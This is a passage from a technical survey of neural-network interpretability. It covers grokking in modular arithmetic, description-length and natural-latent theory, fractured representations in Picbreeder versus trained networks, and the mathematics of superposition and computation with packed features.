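1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This is the position of a on a circle, at the angle wa. The embedding does the same for b.
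2. The attention and neuron layers combine these values into the position of the sum, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. For k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

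Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing parts of the computation. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output. It fell by 70% when they removed every frequency except those five, so the rest of what the network computed had been slightly harmful. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, accounted for almost all of the map from neurons to answers. Most neurons could also be understood individually, because a simple formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512.

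They could then look for the algorithm in earlier versions of the network. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually switched to the trigonometric algorithm on the training pairs, while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the remains of the memorized solution disappeared, so the sudden change in behavior came at the end of a gradual internal change.

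The main pressure toward this change came from weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step and so favors solutions with smaller weights. Low training loss did not cause the change by itself, since the memorizing network already had it. Without weight decay or some other regularization (a pressure toward simpler solutions), the networks never grokked. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma and colleagues describe a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights with every additional training example, while the generalizing circuit needs about the same, so with enough examples the generalizing circuit needs smaller weights than the memorizing one. Barez and colleagues note that this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing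 when training continues on a smaller dataset.

One answer modulo 113 takes about 6.8 bits, so a table for the 3,831 training pairs takes about 26,000 bits and grows with every new pair, while the rule for addition stays the same length. Nanda and colleagues also found that with enough training data, training loss and test loss fall together. Pretraining on a very large body of text is probably closer to that situation, because a language model can't memorize most of the text.

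### Does the network become simpler?

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured the description length of small transformers as they learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Initialization and training leave a lot of random detail in a network's weights, which an ordinary compression program has to store, so they allowed any simplification of the weights that changed the loss by less than a set amount. Within that limit, they rounded the weights, approximated the weight matrices with fewer independent directions, and searched for the combination that gave the smallest compressed file.

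The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive compression. For all four operations, the description length rose while the network memorized and fell as it generalized. Networks without regularization kept a high description length and never generalized. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the raw weights directly, the curve looked almost flat, which hid the change. Even the best files were still too large for the standard formulas to guarantee anything about test error.

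Other measures show a similar fall. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) uses the "linear mapping number", roughly the number of different linear functions a network applies across its inputs. In three small tasks, this number fell steadily between memorization and generalization. In one task, which combined binary numbers digit by digit, it rose again briefly after the network had generalized. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, trained a much larger, 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. They replaced each weight with one of four symbols, according to its rank within its layer, and estimated the complexity of the simplest program that could produce the resulting patterns. Shrinking all the weights equally would not change this estimate. It stayed high during memorization and dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. By the end of training, the numbers lay on a ring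 in the embedding, and the researchers could bypass the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 with almost no loss of accuracy.

It is less clear whether the simplification causes the generalization. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices, roughly the number of independent directions they use. Their transformers memorized the training data within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after a model reached that accuracy, however long it took to get there, and forcing the rank to be low did not speed up grokking. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking, not its cause.

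DeMoss and colleagues, by contrast, produced grokking with a penalty on effective rank, but they combined it with weight decay and random noise in the weights, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of rank. Low rank is also only one kind of simplicity. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the sum of the squared weights was already falling while the algorithm formed, well before the test loss dropped. For legibility, the cause matters less than the outcome, and in these studies the networks that generalized ended up simpler than when they had only memorized.

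A shorter description is not necessarily one that people recognize. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but earlier researchers found that their solutions used nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the wrong choice of frequencies. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions in this list (2 and 3) and read off the fifth entry, 5, which is 12 modulo 7. The network multiplies in a similar way, by adding positions on a circle. In the frequencies that suit this ordering, its embedding is sparse and its neurons fall into clean groups. This structure was already in the weights, but researchers had to reorder the numbers to see it.

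There can also be more than one compact solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changes to the training settings produced different circuits for addition. One-layer transformers used a handful of frequencies, while simpler networks without attention used nearly all the available ones. The paper looks for a single abstract algorithm behind these variants. If one exists, people could recognize the general method and still have to work out each network's version of it.

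All of these tasks have a short, exact rule that mathematicians already knew, but most text does not follow such a rule. Nanda and colleagues also stress how much manual work even this tiny network required. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends part of the theory to the Pythia language models and finds that a measure of complexity from singular learning theory, based on the shape of the loss around the trained weights, closely tracks how far the models can be compressed. This makes description length measurable in larger models but doesn't show that a shorter description is easier to read.

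### When two predictors must share a variable

The idea of "natural abstractions" is that many kinds of minds in the same environment will arrive at the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, one agent can be sure of finding its own variable inside another agent's model. Their proof does not refer to any particular network, and how far separately trained models arrive at the same concepts is an empirical question.

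Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each latent Λ must account for everything the two parts have in common. Once Λ is known, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Alice's latent is "natural" if it also meets a condition called redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to determine it:

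Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions. Measuring either region gives the temperature almost exactly, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one region from the motion of the particles in the other.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Alice's latent can be calculated from X₁ alone or X₂ alone, so it is part of what they share. Bob's latent must account for everything they share, so it determines Alice's latent.

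The converse also holds, so no weaker condition on Alice's latent would give the same guarantee. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent, because X₁ accounts for everything it shares with X₂. He could also use all of X₂. If Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's whichever he chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the experiment. The two batches nearly always have the same majority side. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other's majority side is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can then determine the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

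A natural latent is also the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, since every other such variable contains it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect that a system will often represent natural latents if it must predict one thing from another through a narrow channel. When capacity is limited, it is better to transmit a temperature than a list of particle speeds. This is a precise version of the optimists' reply, in which the limited capacity that worries pessimists favors a familiar concept. However, the proof does not cover this expectation, which is an intuition about well-optimized systems.

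The theorem also gives little help in finding the variable. It guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but that function could be extremely complicated. Suppose Bob's latent is the temperature after a one-to-one scrambling of its values. It still satisfies both conditions, and Alice's temperature is still a function of it, but nobody can read it without the key. The theorem applies equally to plain and scrambled codes, but the difference matters greatly to an interpretability researcher, who has to read the code. In a real network, the researcher would also have to work out which of many thousands of activations make up the latent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still match words to latents, which is hard.

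The conditions may also fail, since many pairs of observations have no natural latent, even an approximate one. And the guarantee applies only where both agents make the same predictions. A model that predicts better than people must disagree with them somewhere, and the theorem doesn't establish whether its variables correspond to theirs in those cases.

### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that good performance produces good internal organization. They propose that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should vary independently interfere with each other. Their ideal is a "unified factored representation", which captures each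 regularity once and keeps independent ones separate. They compare the fractured entangled kind to copy-and-paste code and the unified factored kind to well-organized software.

Their test case comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image was the output of a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its color. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the site created variations by mutating and combining the networks behind them. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in standard layers without changing what it computes. They then took a second network with the same architecture and random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull by gradient descent (small adjustments that reduce the error). After 100,000 steps, its picture looked identical to the original.

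Because the only inputs are pixel positions, each neuron's response to every possible input can be displayed as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. All but 24 of its neuron pictures repeat earlier ones. In the trained network, the neuron pictures are irregular patchworks, and the skull becomes symmetric only at the output.

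Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways with no obvious meaning. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network does nothing but swing the stem.

The trained network might be orderly along directions other than its individual neurons, as the multiplication networks were. Kumar and colleagues tried the directions found by principal component analysis, and the pictures looked only slightly better. They also varied the weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and again found meaningful changes in the Picbreeder network and distortions in the trained one. This doesn't rule out an order that no simple rotation reveals.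 Standard networks showed the same disorder, so it isn't specific to networks that mix unusual activation functions.

The comparison is less suitable for judging compression. The network was trained only to reduce the error on 65,536 pixels, all of which it saw in training. Nothing rewarded a short description, and there were no unseen pixels to predict. Networks without weight decay failed to grok under much the same conditions. The Picbreeder skull seems to be the more compact of the two, since it defines its symmetric parts once and uses them twice. The experiment is therefore consistent with the grokking result that the more compact solution is easier to read. It undermines the assumption that a network with low training loss must have found that solution.

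Picbreeder's users may also have selected for legibility without knowing it. People are drawn to symmetry, and a network that varies in ways they recognize gives them more to choose from. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of the skull's ancestry, long before the image was a skull, and everything later built on it. In an earlier study that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary algorithm ran with fixed target images and no human guidance. It produced networks with significantly more neurons and connections than the originals, so the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

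Kumar and colleagues' evidence for language models is mostly indirect. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three attempts, but made the same mistake each time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen items in a list of numbers but not chosen words in a sentence. These failures fit the idea that a model has separate mechanisms for the same task, but a wrong total could also arise if one shared mechanism received the wrong numbers. Kumar and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from studies of networks' internals. A network trained on the board game Othello tracks the board with a large collection of narrow rules, and a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly with a rule of thumb for numbers near 40 and 50. Each of these rules is readable, but the full collection may be too long to be useful.

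Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry. But compression should affect the two differently, because fractured circuitry wastes capacity by storing the same regularity twice, while superposition saves capacity. A network under more pressure to compress should therefore become less fractured, even if it packs its features more tightly.

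Such pressure would not necessarily separate things that people think of as separate. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest description of one skull need not include a control for the jaw. Learning such a control requires data in which jaws move independently, or a search like Picbreeder's. They accept that much more data might unify fractured representations, perhaps through something like grokking, but they expect the problem to persist at the frontiers of knowledge, where data is scarce.

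*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tests how transformers represent data with independent parts. Small transformers were trained to predict sequences produced by five sources at once. If each source has three hidden states, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and tracking their joint probabilities takes 242 dimensions. Tracking each source separately takes two dimensions per source, or 10 in total, and loses nothing if the sources are independent. Through ordinary next-token prediction, the transformers learned this factored form, which was both more compact and made of recognizable parts. One experiment used sources that could not be separated without losing accuracy, so a transformer could not represent them both compactly and exactly.

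*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that tests of outputs can't settle the dispute, because two networks can be identical in everything anyone observes and still respond differently when someone intervenes on their internals, for example by training them further. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses networks from Picbreeder and other sources to study how internal organization affects how much a network forgets when it learns something new. It reports that orderly networks forget less. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to produce that order by adding a second term to the training loss that rewards tidy internals. The term is based on an autoencoder that models regular activation patterns like those in Picbreeder's networks.

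## Superposition: storing more features than there are dimensions

Kumar and colleagues suspect that superposition is a by-product of disorganized circuitry. The more common explanation is that it lets a network store more features than it has dimensions, which helps when leaving out a useful feature would hurt performance more than the interference from including it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to draw. Its toy model is the clearest support for the claim that better compression requires a denser code, and it also shows where that claim stops holding.

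### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues made up their data, so they knew the true features in advance. An input x is a list of m numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity of the features, so at S = 0.9 each feature is active a tenth of the time. The network squeezes x into d dimensions, where d is smaller than m, and then tries to restore it:

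h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i in the smaller space. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that same direction and adds a bias bᵢ. The ReLU function then replaces negative results with zero. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

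In a real model, importance would correspond to how much a feature improves the predictions.

When a network has two dimensions to store five features of unequal importance, what it stores depends on the features' sparsity, S. If every feature is always active, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and ignores the other three. At S = 0.8 it stores four features in two pairs, and the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At S = 0.9 it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

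Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and have an overlap (the cosine of the angle) of 0.31, while all other pairs are 144° apart and have an overlap of −0.81. If the directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, at full strength, then the five readings before the bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. The network reduces the two false readings of 0.31 with a slightly negative bias, and lengthens the directions to make up for what the bias subtracts from the correct reading.

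The errors are larger when two features are active at once. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) gives an example in which features 1 and 2 are both active and feature 1 reads 1.31 instead of 1. Features 1 and 3 together are worse, because each reads only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. The pentagon is still a good solution at S = 0.9 because two or more of the five features are active in only about 8% of inputs.

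ReLU is essential here. Without it, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second grows with every overlap, whether positive or negative. In this linear version, storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss. With ReLU, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss as long as only one feature is active, which is why superposition first appears as pairs of features pointing in opposite directions.

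### When sharing a dimension pays

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can keep only the first feature (W = [1, 0]), keep only the second (W = [0, 1]), or store both in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]). Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, and the features have importance 1 and I.

If the network drops the second feature, it does best by always outputting that feature's average value, which gives an expected loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). The opposite pair makes no error unless both features are active. Each reading is then off by the smaller of the two values, so the expected loss over all inputs is (1 + I)p²/6. For rare features, the loss from dropping one is therefore roughly proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p².

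Sharing beats dropping the second feature when I, the second feature's importance relative to the first, is greater than 2p/(4 − 5p), where p is the probability that each feature is active. If each feature is active 10% of the time, sharing is better than dropping either one as long as the second is between 0.06 and 17.5 times as important as the first. At 50%, the range narrows to between 0.67 and 1.5 times, and above 57% sharing is never best.

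At each boundary the best arrangement changes suddenly, and Elhage and colleagues found similar jumps in trained networks. They call this a phase change, like the freezing of water. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version of this case without a bias and found that some of the transitions are gradual. He also found another solution for common, important features, in which both features point the same way, so the network cannot distinguish them.

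Larger networks need a measure of how much room each feature gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is the share of a dimension that the feature receives. It is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair. In the pentagon it is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655), or 2/5. The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than d, the number of dimensions.

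Elhage and colleagues, who use the same measure under another name, trained networks to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. The features' shares of a dimension clustered at a few fractions, each matching a regular arrangement, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. They suspect that this geometry is partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed total to be divided among features. The loss is lowest when a little more capacity would reduce it by the same amount for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets a dimension to itself if, even with a full dimension, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by more than this amount. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small addition would reduce the loss by less. Features therefore share dimensions only when the benefit of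 extra capacity shrinks as a feature gets more of it, which in their models happens only when features are sparse.

They worked this out exactly for a network that has to compute the sum of its features' squares, weighted by importance. A feature shares dimensions when its importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is the reduction in error, per dimension, needed to justify giving a feature more space. The kurtosis, k, measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If a feature is active with probability p, and its active values are spread uniformly around zero, then k = 1.8/p. At p = 0.1, features share if their importance is between 12% and 100% of λ. At p = 0.01, the lower limit drops to about 1%, which allows many more features to share.

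Capacity does not show which features share dimensions with each other. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, features often form small groups that interfere only within the group, and with a suitable choice of axes each neuron would mix just a few features. In Scherlis and colleagues' quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions overlap in one large group, so each neuron mixes many of them regardless of the choice of axes. Two layers can therefore be equally dense while one is much harder to read neuron by neuron.

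### Does a lower loss mean a denser code?

Since total capacity is at most d, the average share of m stored features is at most d/m. A network that lowers its loss by storing more features at the same width has to give each one a smaller share on average. This increases overlap. If all directions have length 1, the squared overlaps of feature i with the others add up to 1/Cᵢ − 1, where Cᵢ is its share of capacity. The average of this sum is at least m/d − 1, which is 1 for two features per dimension and 9 for ten.

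Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by penalizing hidden activity, but this increased the loss. They also tested adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately disturbed to exploit interference. The networks' vulnerability to these inputs more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition, but eliminating it took disturbances 80% as large as the original inputs.

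A wider network can store more features without packing them more densely. In the toy model, when there are many equally important features, doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of stored features. Making the features sparser did increase the number stored per dimension, but it also changed the task, and Elhage and colleagues point out that losses on different tasks are not comparable.

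Whether real models become denser as they grow depends on which features are still missing. Language has a very long tail of rare features. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people who are presumably mentioned in fewer than one in a million tokens. They expect that even very large networks may keep many features in superposition, although any particular feature should get its own neuron in a large enough network. A larger model could make existing features clearer while packing in new, rarer ones, and only measurements in real models can show what happens on average.

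*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare ones. Frequency makes a feature more valuable in training, but importance for safety does so only if the feature also improves predictions. A rare sign of deception could matter greatly to people but barely affect the loss, so training could easily leave it among the tightly packed features.

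### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

The arithmetic for the toy networks also applies to a layer of realistic width. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and stores a million features as random vectors of length 1. The squared overlap of two such vectors averages 1/4,096, so a typical overlap is about 1/64, or 0.016.

Suppose that 50 features are active, each at strength 1. To check for some other feature, a reader takes the dot product with its direction, which should give 0. Each active feature adds a small error that is as likely to be positive as negative. The squares of these errors add up, so the typical total error is √(50/4,096), or about 0.11. If the reader counts a feature as present when its dot product is above 0.5, a false alarm requires an error more than 4.5 times the typical size. This happens about three times in a million, so there are around three false alarms among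 the million features. The reader also almost never misses one of the 50 active features.

| Features stored | Active at once | Typical error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 | 0.11 | about 3 |
| 8 million | 50 | 0.11 | about 24 |
| 1 million | 400 | 0.31 | about 55,000 |

Storing eight times as many features multiplies the false alarms by only eight, but having eight times as many active at once multiplies them by roughly 18,000. The reader then also misses about 22 of the 400 active features. The first and last rows have the same density, 244 features per dimension, but the reading works in only one of them. Interference therefore depends much more on the number of features active at once, relative to the width, than on the density in the pessimists' argument.

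Training can arrange features' directions so that they interfere less. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to place correlated features at right angles, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. The overlap is then mostly between features that are rarely active at the same time.

This code is far from Shannon's limit. There are about 2⁷⁸² ways to choose 50 features out of a million, so identifying the active ones takes about 782 bits. Even with another 16 bits for the strength of each active feature, the total is 1,582 bits, or 2.4% of the 65,536 bits in 4,096 16-bit activations. An ideal code could fit the same information into 99 activations, but it would look random to anyone without the codebook, and no single dot product would reveal a feature.

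### How close to an ideal code?

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculate this ideal for the toy model. If each value has B bits of precision, the number of dimensions needed per feature is

R = p + [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]/B.

The first term accounts for the values of the active features, and the second for which features are active. When B is large and features are not extremely rare, R is close to p. Marshall and Kirchner report that this fits Elhage and colleagues' networks well, except where the networks arrange features in regular patterns such as opposite pairs.

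The fit is weaker evidence of near-ideal coding than it may seem, because the formula applies to codes that preserve every value exactly, while the toy networks make errors whenever several features are active together. For the layer with a million features, the formula gives the 99 dimensions calculated above, about a fortieth of the example's 4,096.

Marshall and Kirchner also conjecture that codes become less interpretable as they approach the ideal. To support this, they construct a task in which a network receives a prime number p, a base g and a number x, and outputs gˣ modulo p. The output is easy to compute, but no known method can recover x from it in a reasonable time, and some encryption relies on that difficulty. The same is true of the network's last layer if it keeps only what the task requires. The example shows that an efficient code can be unreadable, but it provides little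 evidence about how often training on text produces one.

Marshall and Kirchner also give a reason why networks might stay away from the ideal. Dropout, a common training technique, sets a random fraction of the activations to zero. With 20% dropout, a code without redundancy would keep only about 11% of its information after ten layers, while a code with error correction can carry 80% of the original capacity through all ten. They found that image networks trained with more dropout developed more redundant codes, but they leave open whether this redundancy makes a layer easier to understand as a whole.

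### Decoding with and without the directions

Researchers can read features better with compressed sensing than by taking one dot product at a time. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a few combined measurements. An activation vector is such a set of measurements, because each coordinate mixes the strengths of many features. Many combinations of feature strengths could produce the same vector, but under suitable conditions the true one has the smallest total strength, and a standard optimization method can find it exactly.

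According to Levine, when s out of m features are active, random directions work with high probability if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times s log(m/s). Leaving out the constant, this expression is about 495 for 50 active features out of a million. Having eight times as many features in total raises it only to about 600, while having eight times as many active at once raises it to about 3,130. Here too, the number of dimensions needed grows much faster with the number of simultaneously active features than with the total number of features.

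Elhage and colleagues explain that if each feature keeps the same chance of being active, the number of features, m, can grow at most in proportion to the number of dimensions. Doubling the number of features also doubles the number active at once, which rules out the exponential growth that the logarithm seems to allow. The limit per dimension can still be high for very sparse features. The toy network should fall short of this limit because it has to decode in a single step, while compressed sensing can use any amount of computation.

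All of this assumes that the directions are known. A researcher with a trained network has its weights and can record its activations, but has no list of features. Levine describes the task as dictionary learning, which means inferring both the directions and the active features from the activations alone. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to attempt this.

Mathematicians have proved that the true directions can be identified when few features are active and they occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Many real features occur together, which breaks the second condition. If "dog" and "leash" nearly always appeared together, one direction for both would describe the data almost as well as two. The network itself can also merge features. When Elhage and colleagues' model has too few dimensions to store two correlated features separately, it stores their sum and discards their difference,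 which no later analysis can recover. Levine's list of open problems includes how overlap, sparsity and correlation together determine when a sparse autoencoder finds the true directions.

Packing many features into a layer makes it hard to read mainly because the features' directions are unknown. With the right dictionary of directions, even a layer with hundreds of features per dimension could be fairly easy to decode. Finding that dictionary also takes a lot of computation. Elhage and colleagues expected that a large language model might need a dictionary with at least a thousand times as many entries as the model has neurons.

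### What the next layer can read

A network's own layers also have to read the code, which limits how scrambled it can be. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, distinguish two senses in which a layer can represent a feature linearly. In the weak sense, some flat boundary separates the activations of inputs that have the feature from those that don't, however narrow the gap. In the strong sense, there is a direction r whose dot product with the activations a(x) is always close to the feature's true value f(x), which is 0 or 1:

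|r·a(x) − f(x)| < ε.

The difference matters when the network has to combine features. If it represents two features only in the weak sense, the next layer may be unable to compute whether both are present. If it represents them in the strong sense, two neurons can each extract one feature, and their outputs give a good estimate of whether both or either is present. A feature therefore needs a clear margin for the next layer to use it readily in this way. A researcher who knows r can read the feature with the same dot product.

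In Marshall and Kirchner's example, x is as inaccessible to the network's later layers as it is to researchers, so encryption-like packing is poorly suited to anything the network still needs. A later layer could contain a key to the code, but the key would then be somewhere in the weights, which researchers also have, though it might be very hard to find. A network could also unscramble a code over several layers. Elhage and colleagues have an unproven intuition that such codes are generally inefficient, because they use up layers and neurons that could do other work.

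### Computing with packed features

Storing features in superposition is easier than computing with them. To test whether computation is also possible, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. One absolute value normally takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so computing all 100 separately would take 200. When features were active at least 30% of the time, each neuron was used for only one feature, and the network left out the less important features. When they were active 1% of the time, some neurons were still used for one feature, while others were used for many. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic, meaning it was used for many features.

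Some neurons could be understood only in pairs. One neuron might receive feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, then send its output to A's answer with weight ½ and to B's answer with weight 2. If A is 1, the neuron outputs 2, which makes A's answer correct but B's too high by 4. If B is −1, B's answer is correct and A's is too high by only ¼. A second neuron pushes B's answer below zero whenever A is positive, and ReLU then removes the error. Someone who examined only the first neuron would conclude that the network makes a large mistake.

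Hänni and colleagues studied the harder task of determining, for every pair of features, whether both are active. A single neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both features are 1. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features take 499,500 neurons.

Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. To check whether both features in a pair are active, the reader averages all the neurons connected to both. If both features are active, all of these neurons respond. Otherwise, the only ones that respond are those whose subsets happen to contain two other active features, or one other alongside an active member of the pair. The average therefore stays close to zero as long as few features are active at once. This simple average works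 for every pair, even though every neuron is highly polysemantic.

The required width grows only as a power of log m, where m is the number of features. If the inputs are in superposition, the theorem in the main text gives a width of about √m, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the abstract gives m^(2/3). In either case, the network computes far more new features than it has neurons.

These results are asymptotic, meaning that they describe very large m, and they cover only features that are either on or off, as Hänni and colleagues acknowledge. The basic proof uses a width proportional to log⁸ m. For 1,000 features, this is about 5 million, ten times as many neurons as the simple method needs. Hänni and colleagues also show that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents all the pairs in the strong sense, which suggests that training could find such solutions. This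 finding also complicates interpretability, because a researcher could accurately read millions of pairs from a layer that has not learned anything. Levine stresses that researchers must change a feature and see whether the network's behavior changes to show that the network uses it.

Errors build up across several such layers. Hänni and colleagues prove that a deep network of width d, with added layers that clean up the interference, can carry out computations that would otherwise take a width of about d^1.5. If we ignore logarithmic factors, d = 4,096 gives a width of 262,144, or 64 features per dimension.

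The number of bits in a layer's weights also limits how much it can compute. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons has about 16.8 million weights, which hold 268 million bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one pair out of a million features takes about 39 bits, so if the next layer reads the results in a fixed way, this layer can compute at most about 7 million arbitrarily chosen pairs. This limit grows with the square of the width, while the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially, so a network can store many more features than it can use in computation.

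*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that a network that computes with more features than neurons must have polysemantic neurons. But a network can have polysemantic neurons without having more features than neurons, because even a few features can be spread across neurons. In 2026, researchers were still disputing whether the mixed responses of real neurons are a sign of superposition.

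It is also unclear whether trained networks use anything like Hänni and colleagues' construction. *Compressed Computation* (2025) separates two problems a layer may face, inputs that already overlap and too few neurons for all the nonlinear steps. The paper describes dense circuits for checking all pairs, whereas Hänni and colleagues' proof uses random subsets. A researcher who looked only for the pattern in the proof could miss the one the network uses.

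### Composition

A network can also save neurons through composition, which means describing an object by combining features that each stand for one property. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes this from superposition. In an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, objects come in four shapes and four colors, which makes 16 kinds. A network could use 16 neurons, one for each kind, or eight, one for each shape and each color, with two active at a time. If each kind gets an arbitrary binary number, four neurons are enough.

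Of the two shorter codes, the one with eight neurons is much easier to read. It represents "red" the same way for every shape, so a network that has learned about red circles and blue squares already has the parts for a red square. In the code with four neurons, a reader can't tell an object's color from its pattern without knowing the whole table. The next layer also has difficulty using this code, because a single weighted sum generally can't pick out all the red objects.

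The gap is wider for objects with more properties. Ten properties with four possible values each allow 1,048,576 combinations. A code with one neuron per combination needs that many neurons, a code with one neuron per value needs 40, and the densest binary code needs 20. Switching from one neuron per combination to one per value provides nearly all of the saving and makes the code easier to understand, while going from 40 neurons to 20 makes it unreadable.

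Olah argues that the two strategies compete for the same space. Twenty neurons that are either on or off have 2²⁰ possible patterns. They can represent 20 features that occur in any combination, because each combination needs its own pattern, or about a million features if no two ever occur together. Sparse features are in between. They combine, but most combinations almost never occur, so a network can reuse the patterns those combinations would have needed. Thorpe's fourth code mixes the strategies in this way, keeping color and shape separate but letting colors overlap with other colors and shapes with other shapes.

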